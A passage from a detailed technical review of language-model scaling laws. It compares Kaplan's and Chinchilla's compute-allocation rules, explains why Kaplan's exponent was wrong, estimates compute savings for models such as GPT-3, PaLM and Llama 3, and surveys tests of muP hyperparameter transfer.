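where c is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP. That gives 1.76 at GPT-3's budget and 1.59 at PaLM's, and it keeps falling toward zero. The two curves look alike over a middle range of budgets and then separate. Ho and colleagues themselves note that they diverge strongly above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which is where all the large models of 2020 to 2022 lie.

So Ho and colleagues probably either rescaled one of the formulas or took only the allocation from Kaplan's formula and evaluated it with the Chinchilla formula. The table tests the second possibility by comparing the published gains with those the Chinchilla formula gives for Kaplan's allocations. At PaLM's budget, Kaplan's formula gives the lowest loss at 566 billion parameters and 745 billion tokens. At $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, taken here as roughly GPT-2's scale, it does so at 9.3 billion parameters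 and 36 billion tokens.

| Scale | March 2024 version | Recalculated, rounded constants | Final version | Recalculated, 240-run refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| PaLM | 4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The match is close enough in all four cases to make the correction a good explanation for the change, though the match is not exact and rescaling one formula might fit equally well. The match also suggests that both versions of the paper use the same loss formula.

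### The same formula with a different old method

A single loss formula still gives very different gains depending on which old allocation is used. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated what a developer loses by following Kaplan's rule. According to the summary in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, the two rules are about equal at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and Chinchilla's is better by a factor of 10 or more at the largest budgets. The estimates in both versions of Ho and colleagues' appendix are all far lower than that.

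Most of the difference comes from the old method. The next table uses the 240-run refit in every row and changes only the allocation. The second row uses Kaplan's formula for limited data, which Ho and colleagues probably used. The last two rows follow Kaplan's actual recommendation, under the two readings given in the section on Kaplan's rule.

| Old allocation | $10^{21}$ FLOP | GPT-3's budget | PaLM's budget |
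|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer trained | not applicable | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Kaplan's limited-data formula | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Kaplan's rule, halved budget | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Kaplan's rule, full budget | 1.4 | 5.4 | 10 |

At PaLM's budget, the choice of which old allocation to use as the baseline changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 6, while correcting the constants changes the estimate for PaLM itself by a factor of about 2. The baseline therefore matters more than DeepMind's fitting error, although the dispute over that error got most of the attention.

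The larger figures are also less certain, because in those cases Kaplan's rule gives so little text per parameter that the only comparable runs in DeepMind's data are the five excluded outliers.

The left-hand column helps explain why the mistake lasted for two years. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule on the halved budget lost about 10%, which is easy to miss among everything else that varies between training runs. At GPT-3's budget, the same developer would have needed almost three times as much compute as necessary. These figures support the suggestion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it soon after it began to matter.

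The post also suggests that the experiments needed to expose the error took a lot of compute. That is less convincing, since even the largest of DeepMind's equal-compute runs used only about 0.5% of Chinchilla's compute.

### What developers would have done next

All the gains so far use the old method's budget as the starting point. If we start from the new method's budget instead, Chinchilla's gain depends on how developers would have used more compute.

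With GPT-3's compute, the best allocation is 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, for which the refit predicts a loss of 1.99. Matching that loss by scaling up GPT-3 at its 1.7 tokens per parameter would have taken 1.6 times as much compute, the same as before. Keeping the text at 300 billion tokens and adding parameters, as most developers did, would have taken a model with about 440 billion parameters and 2.5 times the compute. For Gopher the corresponding factor is 4.9, with a model of 1.4 trillion parameters. By this measure, "a factor of 4 at least" was a reasonable guess.

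A developer who sticks to 300 billion tokens cannot match the best allocation at budgets above about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The data penalty for 300 billion tokens is 0.132, and adding parameters does not reduce it. Above that budget, the best allocation has a total reducible loss below 0.132, so the gain counted from the new method's budget is infinite. PaLM's budget was already past this point, but Google trained it on 780 billion tokens.

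The estimated gain is finite but still large when measured against the old budget of 300 billion tokens. A developer with $10^{25}$ FLOP would have trained a model of 5.6 trillion parameters on that many tokens and used about 13 times as much compute as necessary. This is again far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. If the developer had kept PaLM's ratio of 1.44 tokens per parameter, the factor would have been 1.7, as it was for PaLM.

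Whether Chinchilla's gain grows with scale depends on the allocation it is compared with. Under Kaplan's rule, or with a fixed amount of training text, the old allocation gets further from the best one as budgets rise, so the gain grows. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that gap hardly changes, and neither does the gain. PaLM fits a fixed ratio better, and Megatron-Turing NLG fits a fixed amount of text.

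### Cheaper use of a smaller model

These estimates don't include the compute saved by running a smaller model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the well-allocated equivalent of GPT-3, with 41 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, would need about a quarter as much compute per token.

Suppose each model processes a trillion tokens for its users. Running GPT-3 would then take $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than its training took, and running the smaller model would take $0.8 \times 10^{23}$. The smaller model saves a factor of 1.6 on training alone and 2.4 on training and use combined. With heavier use, the combined saving approaches 4.3, the ratio of the two models' sizes.

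Developers who train on more data than Chinchilla's rule recommends use extra training compute to get a still smaller model. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that Meta's Llama 3 70B needed about 3 times as much training compute as a Chinchilla-style model with the same loss, but has only 27% as many parameters, so it takes 3.7 times less compute to run. If measured only by compute-equivalent gain for training, two thirds of the model's training compute would count as wasted.

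The estimates also leave out the cost of obtaining the additional text. To match GPT-3 with a 41-billion-parameter model, OpenAI would have needed 780 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. The formula assumes that the extra text is as good as the rest and that the model is trained on it only once. A developer who had to repeat text or use worse text would have saved less than estimated.

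## 2024: Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

DeepMind attributed part of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and its own 0.50 to the learning-rate schedule. In June 2024, two independent teams instead attributed the gap to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters, and one also found that badly chosen hyperparameters contributed. If hyperparameters did contribute, the gains from Chinchilla and from hyperparameter transfer partly overlap.

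### Small models are mostly embeddings

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) starts with the fact that DeepMind included embeddings in its parameter counts and Kaplan's team did not. This hardly matters for a model of GPT-3's size, but Kaplan's smallest model had only 768 non-embedding parameters.

A Transformer's layers contain about $12\,l\,d^2$ parameters, where $l$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. If depth grows in step with width, this is proportional to $d^3$. The embeddings, with $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, are only proportional to $d$, so they grow as the cube root of the rest. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to DeepMind's list of models:

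$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up 99.8% of all parameters when N is 768, half when N is about 10 million, and 3.5% when N is 1.5 billion.

Now suppose that the Chinchilla formula is correct for the total count. Among very small models, the total grows only as $N^{1/3}$, so the parameter penalty shrinks as $N^{-\alpha/3}$ instead of $N^{-\alpha}$. The best model size grows as compute to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and with Epoch's corrected constants the change from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/3$ gives

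$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = 0.51 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{\beta}{\alpha/3+\beta} = 0.76$$

Enlarging the layers of a tiny model barely changes its total size, so N has to grow quickly for the total to grow as fast as the amount of training text.

Between the two extremes, the exponent changes with N. According to Pearce and Song's equations, it rises to about 0.98 near N = 2 million and falls to 0.53 by 1.5 billion. Kaplan's largest models were therefore close to Chinchilla's rule, and the smaller ones pulled the fitted line away from it.

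To see what exponent Kaplan's team would have measured, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, with N from 790 to 1.58 billion. They left embeddings out of both the parameter and compute counts, found the best model at each budget, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's. So a researcher could measure roughly Kaplan's exponent even if Chinchilla's rule were exactly true.

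The same artificial data also nearly reproduced Kaplan's law for loss. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve with no constant E, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.069, compared with Kaplan's −0.057.

The simulation extrapolates the formula to much smaller models. DeepMind's smallest model had 44 million parameters, about 100 times the total size of the smallest simulated one. Pearce and Song therefore trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, choosing the best of four learning rates for each. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect. The exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 whether the learning rate was constant, decayed over a single run length for each model, or decayed over six different run lengths for each model.

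### Fixing Kaplan's experiment step by step

Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiment and corrected it in stages. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, with budgets up to $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The project took over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent after each correction and the best model size it implies at Chinchilla's compute.

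| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's compute, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

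The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for using batches that were too large for small models.

The output layer has as many parameters as the embeddings but, unlike an embedding lookup, takes significant compute. Leaving it out of the parameter count excludes 94% of the smallest model's parameters and 8% of the largest model's.

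**Warmup.** Developers usually start a run with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually. Kaplan's team did this over 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Many small models would ideally have finished training before the warmup ended, so they needed extra tokens to complete it. This made the estimated best number of tokens too high at small compute budgets, so the estimate grew too slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

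Kaplan's schedule decayed the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but at these budgets no model should have trained on more than 10 billion, so the rate hardly fell. DeepMind proposed matching the decay to the length of each run. This improved the models considerably, including the largest, but only lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571.

**Tuning.** With Kaplan's batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues ran 642 trials on models of up to 221 million parameters, varying the batch size, the learning rate and $\beta_2$, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates. In the rules they fitted to the results, the batch size grows roughly as $N^{2/3}$ and the learning rate falls roughly as $N^{-1/3}$, so the smallest model got batches of 20 sequences and the largest got 640. On the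 901-million-parameter model, the predicted settings beat all 12 alternatives they tried.

The tuning could have been circular, because every trial used 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio. Porian and colleagues checked this by estimating the loss with ideal settings at other ratios. Over the budgets where they had enough data, the exponent fell from 0.483 to 0.457, further from Kaplan's.

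Li and colleagues object that each fit uses only 16 training runs and relies on losses interpolated between checkpoints. This is true of the fits without matched decay, where a single run per model supplied losses for many budgets. But the exponents from the two datasets differ by at most 0.03 at every step, which would be unlikely if the fits were mostly noise.

### How much was the counting to blame?

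The two teams agree that the count, not learning-rate decay, was the largest single cause, but they disagree about how much it explains. Pearce and Song can account for the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 without mentioning warmup. In Porian and colleagues' sequence, counting the last layer accounts for 0.13 of the total drop of 0.34, the warmup for 0.10, and tuning and decay together for 0.11.

The two results differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began near the raw 0.88. The order of the corrections also matters. Changing the count moved the exponent by 0.25 in Pearce and Song's experiment, where the learning rates were already tuned, and by half as much in Porian and colleagues' experiment, where they were not. The shares in the table therefore apply only to the order in which those corrections were made.

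Later work mostly supports the counting explanation:

- *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), on networks that communicate in brief pulses, fits one set of runs in three ways. The exponent is 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 when the count follows the compute used in matrix multiplication, and 0.56 with all parameters.
- *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports 0.742 without embeddings for small two-layer Transformers, and nearly equal growth of parameters and tokens with them.
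- When Schaeffer and colleagues subtracted a fixed number of parameters from each of DeepMind's models, which roughly imitates leaving out embeddings, the best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew, as it does under Kaplan's rule.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), by contrast, compares six ways of counting parameters and concludes that the choice makes little difference even for small models, because each count yields a reasonable scaling law. But a good fit to the available runs does not determine the best allocation for larger ones. In the spiking-network study, the three counts fitted equally well but gave exponents from 0.56 to 0.75.

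### What the tuning step was worth

The last row of Porian and colleagues' table shows that tuning hyperparameters changes the estimated best model size. At Chinchilla's compute, extrapolating from their small models gave a best size of 183 billion parameters when every size used the same settings, and 77 billion when the settings were tuned. A developer who relied on the untuned experiments would have built a model 2.4 times too large.

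The misallocation formula from the previous section converts this into compute. With Epoch's corrected constants, a model 2.4 times the best size has a reducible loss 4.8% too high, which corresponds to a factor of $1.048^{5.6}$, or about 1.3, in training compute. The tuning step saved that much purely by leading to a better choice of model size. This estimate is this reference's own, and it uses coefficients fitted to DeepMind's runs, which had different text and settings.

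The result is uncertain for three reasons. Porian and colleagues' range for the larger model, 152 to 240 billion parameters, allows a gain of 1.2 to 1.6. Both model sizes are extrapolated to 23,000 times the largest budget in the experiments. Finally, a 4.8% excess in reducible loss is about 0.4% of the total loss, whereas *Skaling* reports that the Chinchilla formula can be wrong by several percent when model size and the amount of text are badly out of balance.

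The comparison also changes two things at once, because the tuned runs didn't use learning-rate decay but the runs behind the 183-billion estimate did. Comparing the tuned runs with the earlier runs that had almost no decay isolates the effect of tuning better. The best size then falls from 292 billion to 77 billion parameters, and the gain is a factor of about 1.9.

In these experiments, tuning lowered the loss of the smallest models by up to 0.5, but the benefit shrank with size and was small for the larger models. This uneven effect distorted the exponent, because bad settings made small models look worse than they were and tilted the line that researchers extended to large ones. A developer relying on that line could choose the wrong size for a large model, even though the same bad settings would barely have affected that model's loss.

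Even at 901 million parameters, tuning directly reduced the loss, from 2.970 with settings close to the original ones to 2.943. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against compute to their tuned models, and on that curve, closing this gap takes about 1.3 times as much compute. They found that larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so the direct gain at Chinchilla's scale was probably smaller.

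### Why the two gains overlap

Good hyperparameters can thus save compute in two ways, by improving the final model and by making small experiments more reliable for choosing its size. Chinchilla's rule provides the second saving without any tuning. A developer whose own experiments suggested 183 billion parameters could have recovered the factor of 1.3 by retuning the small models or by adopting 20 tokens per parameter. Doing both would still have saved a factor of 1.3, not $1.3^2$, or 1.7.

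Multiplying the gain from allocation by the gain from hyperparameter transfer therefore counts this saving twice if the transfer figure includes the benefit of better scaling experiments. The saving is not counted twice if the transfer figure comes from comparing two models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* made that kind of comparison, so the estimated gain of about 2x derived from it includes no gain from allocation, whatever its other problems.

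The overlap is smaller for developers who used Kaplan's published rule than for those who ran their own untuned experiments. The adjustment of the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 had already corrected for the batch size. When Porian and colleagues combined their tuned settings with Kaplan's count and long warmup, they got an exponent just over 0.71 and a best model size of 730 billion parameters, close to the published rule. The remaining error came from the count, which is unrelated to tuning, and the warmup, a hyperparameter that muP does not set.

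Neither team used muP, and it would not have supplied the batch sizes or the values of $\beta_2$ that Porian and colleagues needed. The closest evidence for what muP could have done comes from a comparison in which Pearce and Song changed only the learning rate. The exponent was 0.58 when all five of their models shared one rate and 0.49 when each had its best rate. That difference is a sizable part of the gap to Kaplan's 0.73, but the models had fewer than 5 million parameters, and the learning rate matters most at that scale.

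## 2022 to 2026: How close to the best allocation developers have come since

Kaplan's exponent was wrong mostly because of how the paper counted parameters and set the warmup, so any developer who repeated the experiment carefully could have found the mistake. If OpenAI found it before the Chinchilla paper came out in March 2022, correcting it still saved OpenAI compute, but that saving can't be credited to the paper.

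### Did other developers find the correction on their own?

The best evidence concerns OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news article from the second half of 2021, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need far more compute. He also expected many people to be surprised by how much AI can improve without more parameters. Since compute is 6ND, the obvious way to use far more of it on a model of similar size is to train on more tokens, which is the change Chinchilla recommended months later.

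The article relies on one attendee's summary of an online meeting, which was taken offline at Altman's request. It does not mention training on more text, and Altman expected most progress to come from better data, better algorithms and fine-tuning. GPT-4 may also have turned out differently. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimates that it has 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. So the remark is evidence of OpenAI's plans in 2021, but weak evidence of what OpenAI knew about allocation.

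*Is the scaling race finally on*, a LessWrong post written soon after the Chinchilla paper, argues that the paper's results mirror OpenAI's decisions over the previous year. The company had stopped enlarging its models and was spending compute on making them commercially useful. It might have done this because it had discovered that its models were too large, or because it had paying customers to serve.

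Around August 2022, a LessWrong commenter claimed, without giving evidence, that all major AI companies had already worked out the Chinchilla results on their own. The blogger nostalgebraist2point0 replied that the paper had been public for over four months and that people had noticed it the day it appeared. By then, a company could easily have known the result without having discovered it itself.

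nostalgebraist2point0 also explains how Kaplan's rule hid its own error. Because developers kept training on about 300 billion tokens, their charts of loss against compute were really charts of loss against model size, and Kaplan's law was roughly right about that. To notice the mistake, someone had to vary the amount of text on purpose.

Still, the test takes little compute. When Meta ran its own for Llama 3, the largest budget it tested was 0.03% of the compute for the final model. By 2022, developers had also reached the scale at which Kaplan's team expected its scaling laws to break down. Someone would probably have run the test within a year or two. OpenAI may well have done so first, but this evidence includes no allocation study from before the Chinchilla paper.

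### Allocation studies after Chinchilla

Several developers later measured the best allocation for their own models and data. *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that Google's PaLM 2 team confirmed in 2023 that parameters and tokens should grow at about equal rates. Czech and colleagues collected other teams' published exponents, including those in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares Transformers with a newer architecture. Meta describes its study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

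The last column of the table shows what the exponents imply for the best number of tokens per parameter when compute grows a thousandfold.

| Study | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Tokens per parameter multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Chinchilla, equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek, early data | 0.450 | 0.550 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, later data | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.72 |
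| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.463 | 0.537 | 1.7 |
| OLMo Hybrid (2025), standard Transformer | 0.458 | 0.542 | 1.8 |
| xLSTM study, standard Transformer | 0.575 | 0.424 | 0.35 |
| Meta (2026), language part of a multimodal model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports similar exponents from another set of equal-compute runs, 0.52 for parameters and 0.48 for tokens.

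Results from DeepSeek's three datasets alone span the whole range found in the later studies. The best ratio depends on the quality of the text, so a developer who changes its data may need to measure the ratio again.

These differences matter much less than their gap from Kaplan's rule. Suppose equal growth is correct, and a developer starts from the best ratio and extrapolates to a thousand times the compute. With the exponents from the xLSTM study or from DeepSeek's OpenWebText2 runs, the model would be about 1.7 times too large. By the misallocation formula, with Epoch's corrected constants, it would take 10% or 11% more compute than necessary. With Kaplan's exponents, the model would be 4.9 times too large and take 2.4 times the necessary compute.

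The studies are good evidence that the correction was right, but not that anyone discovered it independently, because all of them came after the Chinchilla paper, and DeepSeek and Meta used its method of equal-compute curves.

### How Meta chose the size of Llama 3

Meta fitted equal-compute curves to models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. Extrapolating the resulting power law to the planned $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Kaplan's rule would have given about 17 trillion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

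Meta's recommendation is 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. But at $10^{22}$ FLOP, the top of the tested range, Meta's power law gives just over 20. Nearly all of the disagreement with Chinchilla comes from extrapolating a small difference in exponents over a 3,800-fold increase in compute.

The extrapolation is also very sensitive to rounding. The July 2024 text of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the token exponent as 0.53, which yields 10.5 trillion tokens at the final budget. The figure that Czech and colleagues cite, 0.537, yields 15.8 trillion.

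If 20 tokens per parameter were optimal for Meta's data, the best model would have had about 560 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter model would then have used about 4% more compute than necessary.

Meta observed that the curves became flatter around their lowest points as budgets grew, and concluded that small changes in allocation would have little effect on the model's performance. That is true of the loss, and the curves flatten because larger budgets leave less reducible loss. But under the Chinchilla formula, a model that is too large by a given factor wastes the same share of compute at every budget.

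### Why a fitted parabola misses the best size

Czech and colleagues showed in March 2026 that fitting parabolas to equal-compute curves gives a biased answer even when the data contain no noise. The reason is that the true curve is not a parabola. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of the model's size divided by the best size. Expanding the misallocation formula around the best size gives the factor by which the reducible loss rises:

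$$r \approx 1 + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}x^2 + \frac{\alpha\beta(\beta-\alpha)}{6}x^3$$

A parabola can match the $x^2$ term but not the $x^3$ term. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the $x^3$ term vanishes, the curve is symmetric and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If $\alpha$ is larger, the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. The parabola's lowest point then shifts toward the gentler side, so the estimated best model is too large.

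The shift depends on the two exponents and the range of sizes tested but not on the budget, so it moves every estimate by the same factor and leaves the slope of the power law unchanged. In a simulation with DeepMind's rounded constants and sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the recommended number of tokens was 5% too low, which wastes less than 0.1% of the compute. With $\alpha$ three times $\beta$, the number was 23% too low, which wastes about 2%.

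Testing the wrong range of sizes causes another bias. Researchers must guess the best size before the experiment, so most of their models may lie on one side of it, which pulls the parabola's minimum toward the middle of the tested range. The slope is still correct, as before, if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget. But if the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the slope changes too, and the error grows as researchers extrapolate. In the worst of the simulations that combined uneven curves with badly placed ranges, the recommended number of tokens was almost 35% too high.

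Czech and colleagues see signs of badly placed ranges in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. They recommend fitting the full loss formula instead of parabolas. They try different pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and solve directly for the best E, A and B for each pair. This avoids the slow search over all five constants, in which DeepMind's optimizer stopped too early. The full fit is also more precise, since the parabola method's exponents had about eight times as much variance even in simulations where that method had no bias.

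### What the 6.5% measures

To estimate the effect on Llama 3, Czech and colleagues recovered the data points from Meta's published chart and fitted them with both the parabola method and the full formula. The parabolas gave a token exponent of 0.5368, matching Meta's. At $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the full formula did, and therefore a model about 38% smaller.

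They then calculated the smallest training compute budget that could reach the same predicted loss with the full formula's allocation, which was 6.5% below the actual budget. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.935, or about 1.07. The figure is plausible because the misallocation formula with Epoch's constants gives a waste of about 7.5% for the same error in model size.

The 90% interval for the saving runs from $412,000 to $2.9 million, or roughly 2% to 14% of the budget. The central estimate of $1.4 million looks about half as large as it should be. It assumes that an H100, the chip Meta used, costs $2 an hour and runs at 50% of its peak speed, which gives $1.4 million only if the peak is about 2,000 trillion operations per second. Meta reported 400 trillion at 41% of peak, which implies a peak of about 1,000 trillion. With that peak, the saving would be about $2.8 million, and both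 ends of the interval would double as well.

The biases in the simulations explain very little of the 6.5%. When the researchers simulated Llama 3's experiment with a range of sizes that drifted badly, the waste was only 0.2%, because Llama 3's two exponents are nearly equal. In the real data, the two methods gave nearly the same answer after the researchers removed points far from the middle of each curve and dropped budgets whose curves were nearly flat. The lowest point of such a curve is hard to locate, so ordinary noise may account for part of the 6.5%.

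The full formula is also an imperfect standard, because its prediction also extends 3,800 times beyond the largest run, and Czech and colleagues assume it is correct at that scale. Their similar test on the digitized Chinchilla runs shows how much the standard matters. They estimated the waste at 37.9%, or 12.5% after filtering, but measured it against a formula fitted to unfiltered data, and a few outliers can strongly affect such a fit.

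Taken at face value, the estimate for Llama 3 supports Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Dividing Meta's recommended token count by 1.6 gives about 10.3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter for a model of roughly 610 billion parameters. Had Meta skipped its own study and used a ratio of 20, it would have wasted only about 0.2% of its compute. Meta actually trained on slightly fewer tokens than its study recommended and wasted about 5%, but the resulting model takes a third less compute to run than one with 610 billion parameters.

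Whichever estimate is right, developers had little compute left to save. With the corrected constants, the large models of 2020 to 2022 used 1.6 to 2.9 times as much compute as necessary, and Llama 3 probably used less than 1.15 times as much. Developers may be able to save more on models that combine text with sound or images, because the exponents for these models are often further apart. In simulations at Llama 3's compute budget, the parabola method wasted 8.0% of the compute for a model of text and audio and 10.1% for another multimodal model. It is harder to say how close the largest closed models came to the best allocation, since their developers rarely publish model sizes or token counts.

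### Small models trained past the optimum

Meta trained Llama 3 70B past the optimum, which made it cheaper to run. It went much further with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the misallocation formula, this took about five times as much training compute as the best allocation would need for the same loss, although the formula is unreliable so far from the optimum. The best-allocated model would have had about 34 billion parameters, so it would take about four times as much compute to process each token. Many developers now use extra training compute to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Erdil traces this shift to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made running models a large part of developers' spending, and treats it as separate from the one-time move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.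 Czech and colleagues say that developers still often train the largest model in a family near the optimum. For the smaller models, developers minimize the total compute for training and use, whereas the gains discussed here are measured in training compute alone.

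## 2023 to 2026: Tests of hyperparameter transfer against its alternatives

By the time Meta trained Llama 3, developers could save very little compute by improving their allocation. How much they could save with hyperparameter transfer depends on what they would do without it. The factor of about 2 from the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* is a poor guide because the experiment compared muTransfer with OpenAI's old settings and also changed two other things. Since 2023, researchers have tested muP against stronger alternatives, mainly a standard parametrization with well-chosen learning rates, and formulas fitted to many small runs.

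### The 2024 tests

Yang and colleagues had shown that their 6.7-billion-parameter model beat its baselines, but they never trained it at other learning rates, so nobody knew whether the transferred rate was the best one. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) tested this on models with 2 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained on about 190 billion tokens. The table gives the final loss at three base learning rates, which the muP rules then adjust for width.

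| Parameters | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.016 | Rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

The middle learning rate performs best at every size, so a developer could have tuned the rate on the smallest model and reused it on one several thousand times larger. With a finer grid, Lingle found that the best rate shifted slightly as the models grew.

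The bottom row also shows the effect of a badly chosen learning rate. Lingle does not convert the losses into compute, but Epoch's corrected Chinchilla constants give a reducible loss of about 0.32 for this model. A rate four times too low adds 0.071, or 22% of that, which is equivalent to wasting about two thirds of the training compute. The transferred rate may also be too low. A parabola through the three losses puts the best rate about twice as high, with a loss 0.008 lower, equivalent to roughly 15% of the compute. Three points are too few to rely on, but the drift could matter more than one would expect from the small differences in loss.

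Lingle also trained standard models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their best learning rate fell by a factor of four each time the width grew by a factor of four. Reusing the narrowest model's rate on the widest gave a loss of 7.25, which means the model learned almost nothing. Reducing the rate in proportion to the increase in width would have given the best rate in the grid every time. The muP models still reached lower losses than the best standard ones. However, the standard models also differed in having trainable scale factors in their normalization layers, the layers that keep values at a steady size. In Lingle's other tests, these factors made the largest muP models worse, so some of muP's advantage may have come from the network design.

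Everett and colleagues made a broader comparison the same year in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, testing several parametrizations with three optimizers. Their models were up to twice as wide as Lingle's but trained on only about 6 billion tokens. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), Everett and colleagues found that a standard parametrization with a separate learning rate for each layer type transferred as well as muP or better. A developer could therefore leave out muP's special rules for attention and the output layer.

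A third project from 2024, u-muP by Blake and colleagues, dealt with the number formats that had caused trouble in the GPT-3 experiment. It combines muP with unit scaling, which keeps the values in every layer at a variance of about 1 so they fit into low-precision formats. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, report that its learning rates also transferred across datasets, batch sizes, depths and training lengths. The main benefit of low precision is that each operation runs faster, which a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP doesn't capture.

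### The embedding layer's learning rate

If a standard parametrization can match muP, some parts of muP must matter more than others. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) looked for the parts that matter most in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, using a stronger baseline than Yang and colleagues had. Their standard parametrization divides every learning rate by the width, as an experienced developer might, and differs from muP in four ways: the learning rate of the embeddings, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial spread of the output weights and the attention multiplier. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these four choices at widths from 128 to 2,048, on about 10 billion tokens each.

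To compare the combinations, they fitted one formula to the losses at every width n and learning rate:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{C\,n^{\gamma}}{2}\left(\nu - \nu_\infty - \frac{B}{n^{\beta}}\right)^2$$

Here $\nu$ is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate. The first two terms give the loss at the best rate, and the last is the penalty for missing it. The formula gives three measures of how well a parametrization transfers:

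- **Predictability** is how closely the formula matches the observed losses. A poor match makes extrapolation from small models unreliable.
- **Robustness** is the exponent $\kappa = \alpha - 2\beta + \gamma$. If the error in the chosen rate shrinks in proportion to $B/n^{\beta}$, the penalty as a share of $A/n^{\alpha}$ changes as $n^{\kappa}$. A negative value means that mistakes matter less for wider models.
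- **Loss at scale** is the gap between $L_\infty$ and the lowest value that any of the parametrizations reaches.

In one muP example, $\kappa$ was −2.6, so doubling the width cut the relative penalty to about a sixth. The standard parametrization was almost as good as muP on robustness and loss at scale, but it was much less predictable. Its error was about three times muP's because its training was unstable near the best learning rate.

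Changing the embedding learning rate alone removed nearly all of this difference. When Kalra and Barkeshli stopped dividing that rate by the width, the standard parametrization matched muP on all three measures. When they lowered the rate in muP instead, muP became unstable too. Lowering it early in a muP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, even after thousands of further updates.

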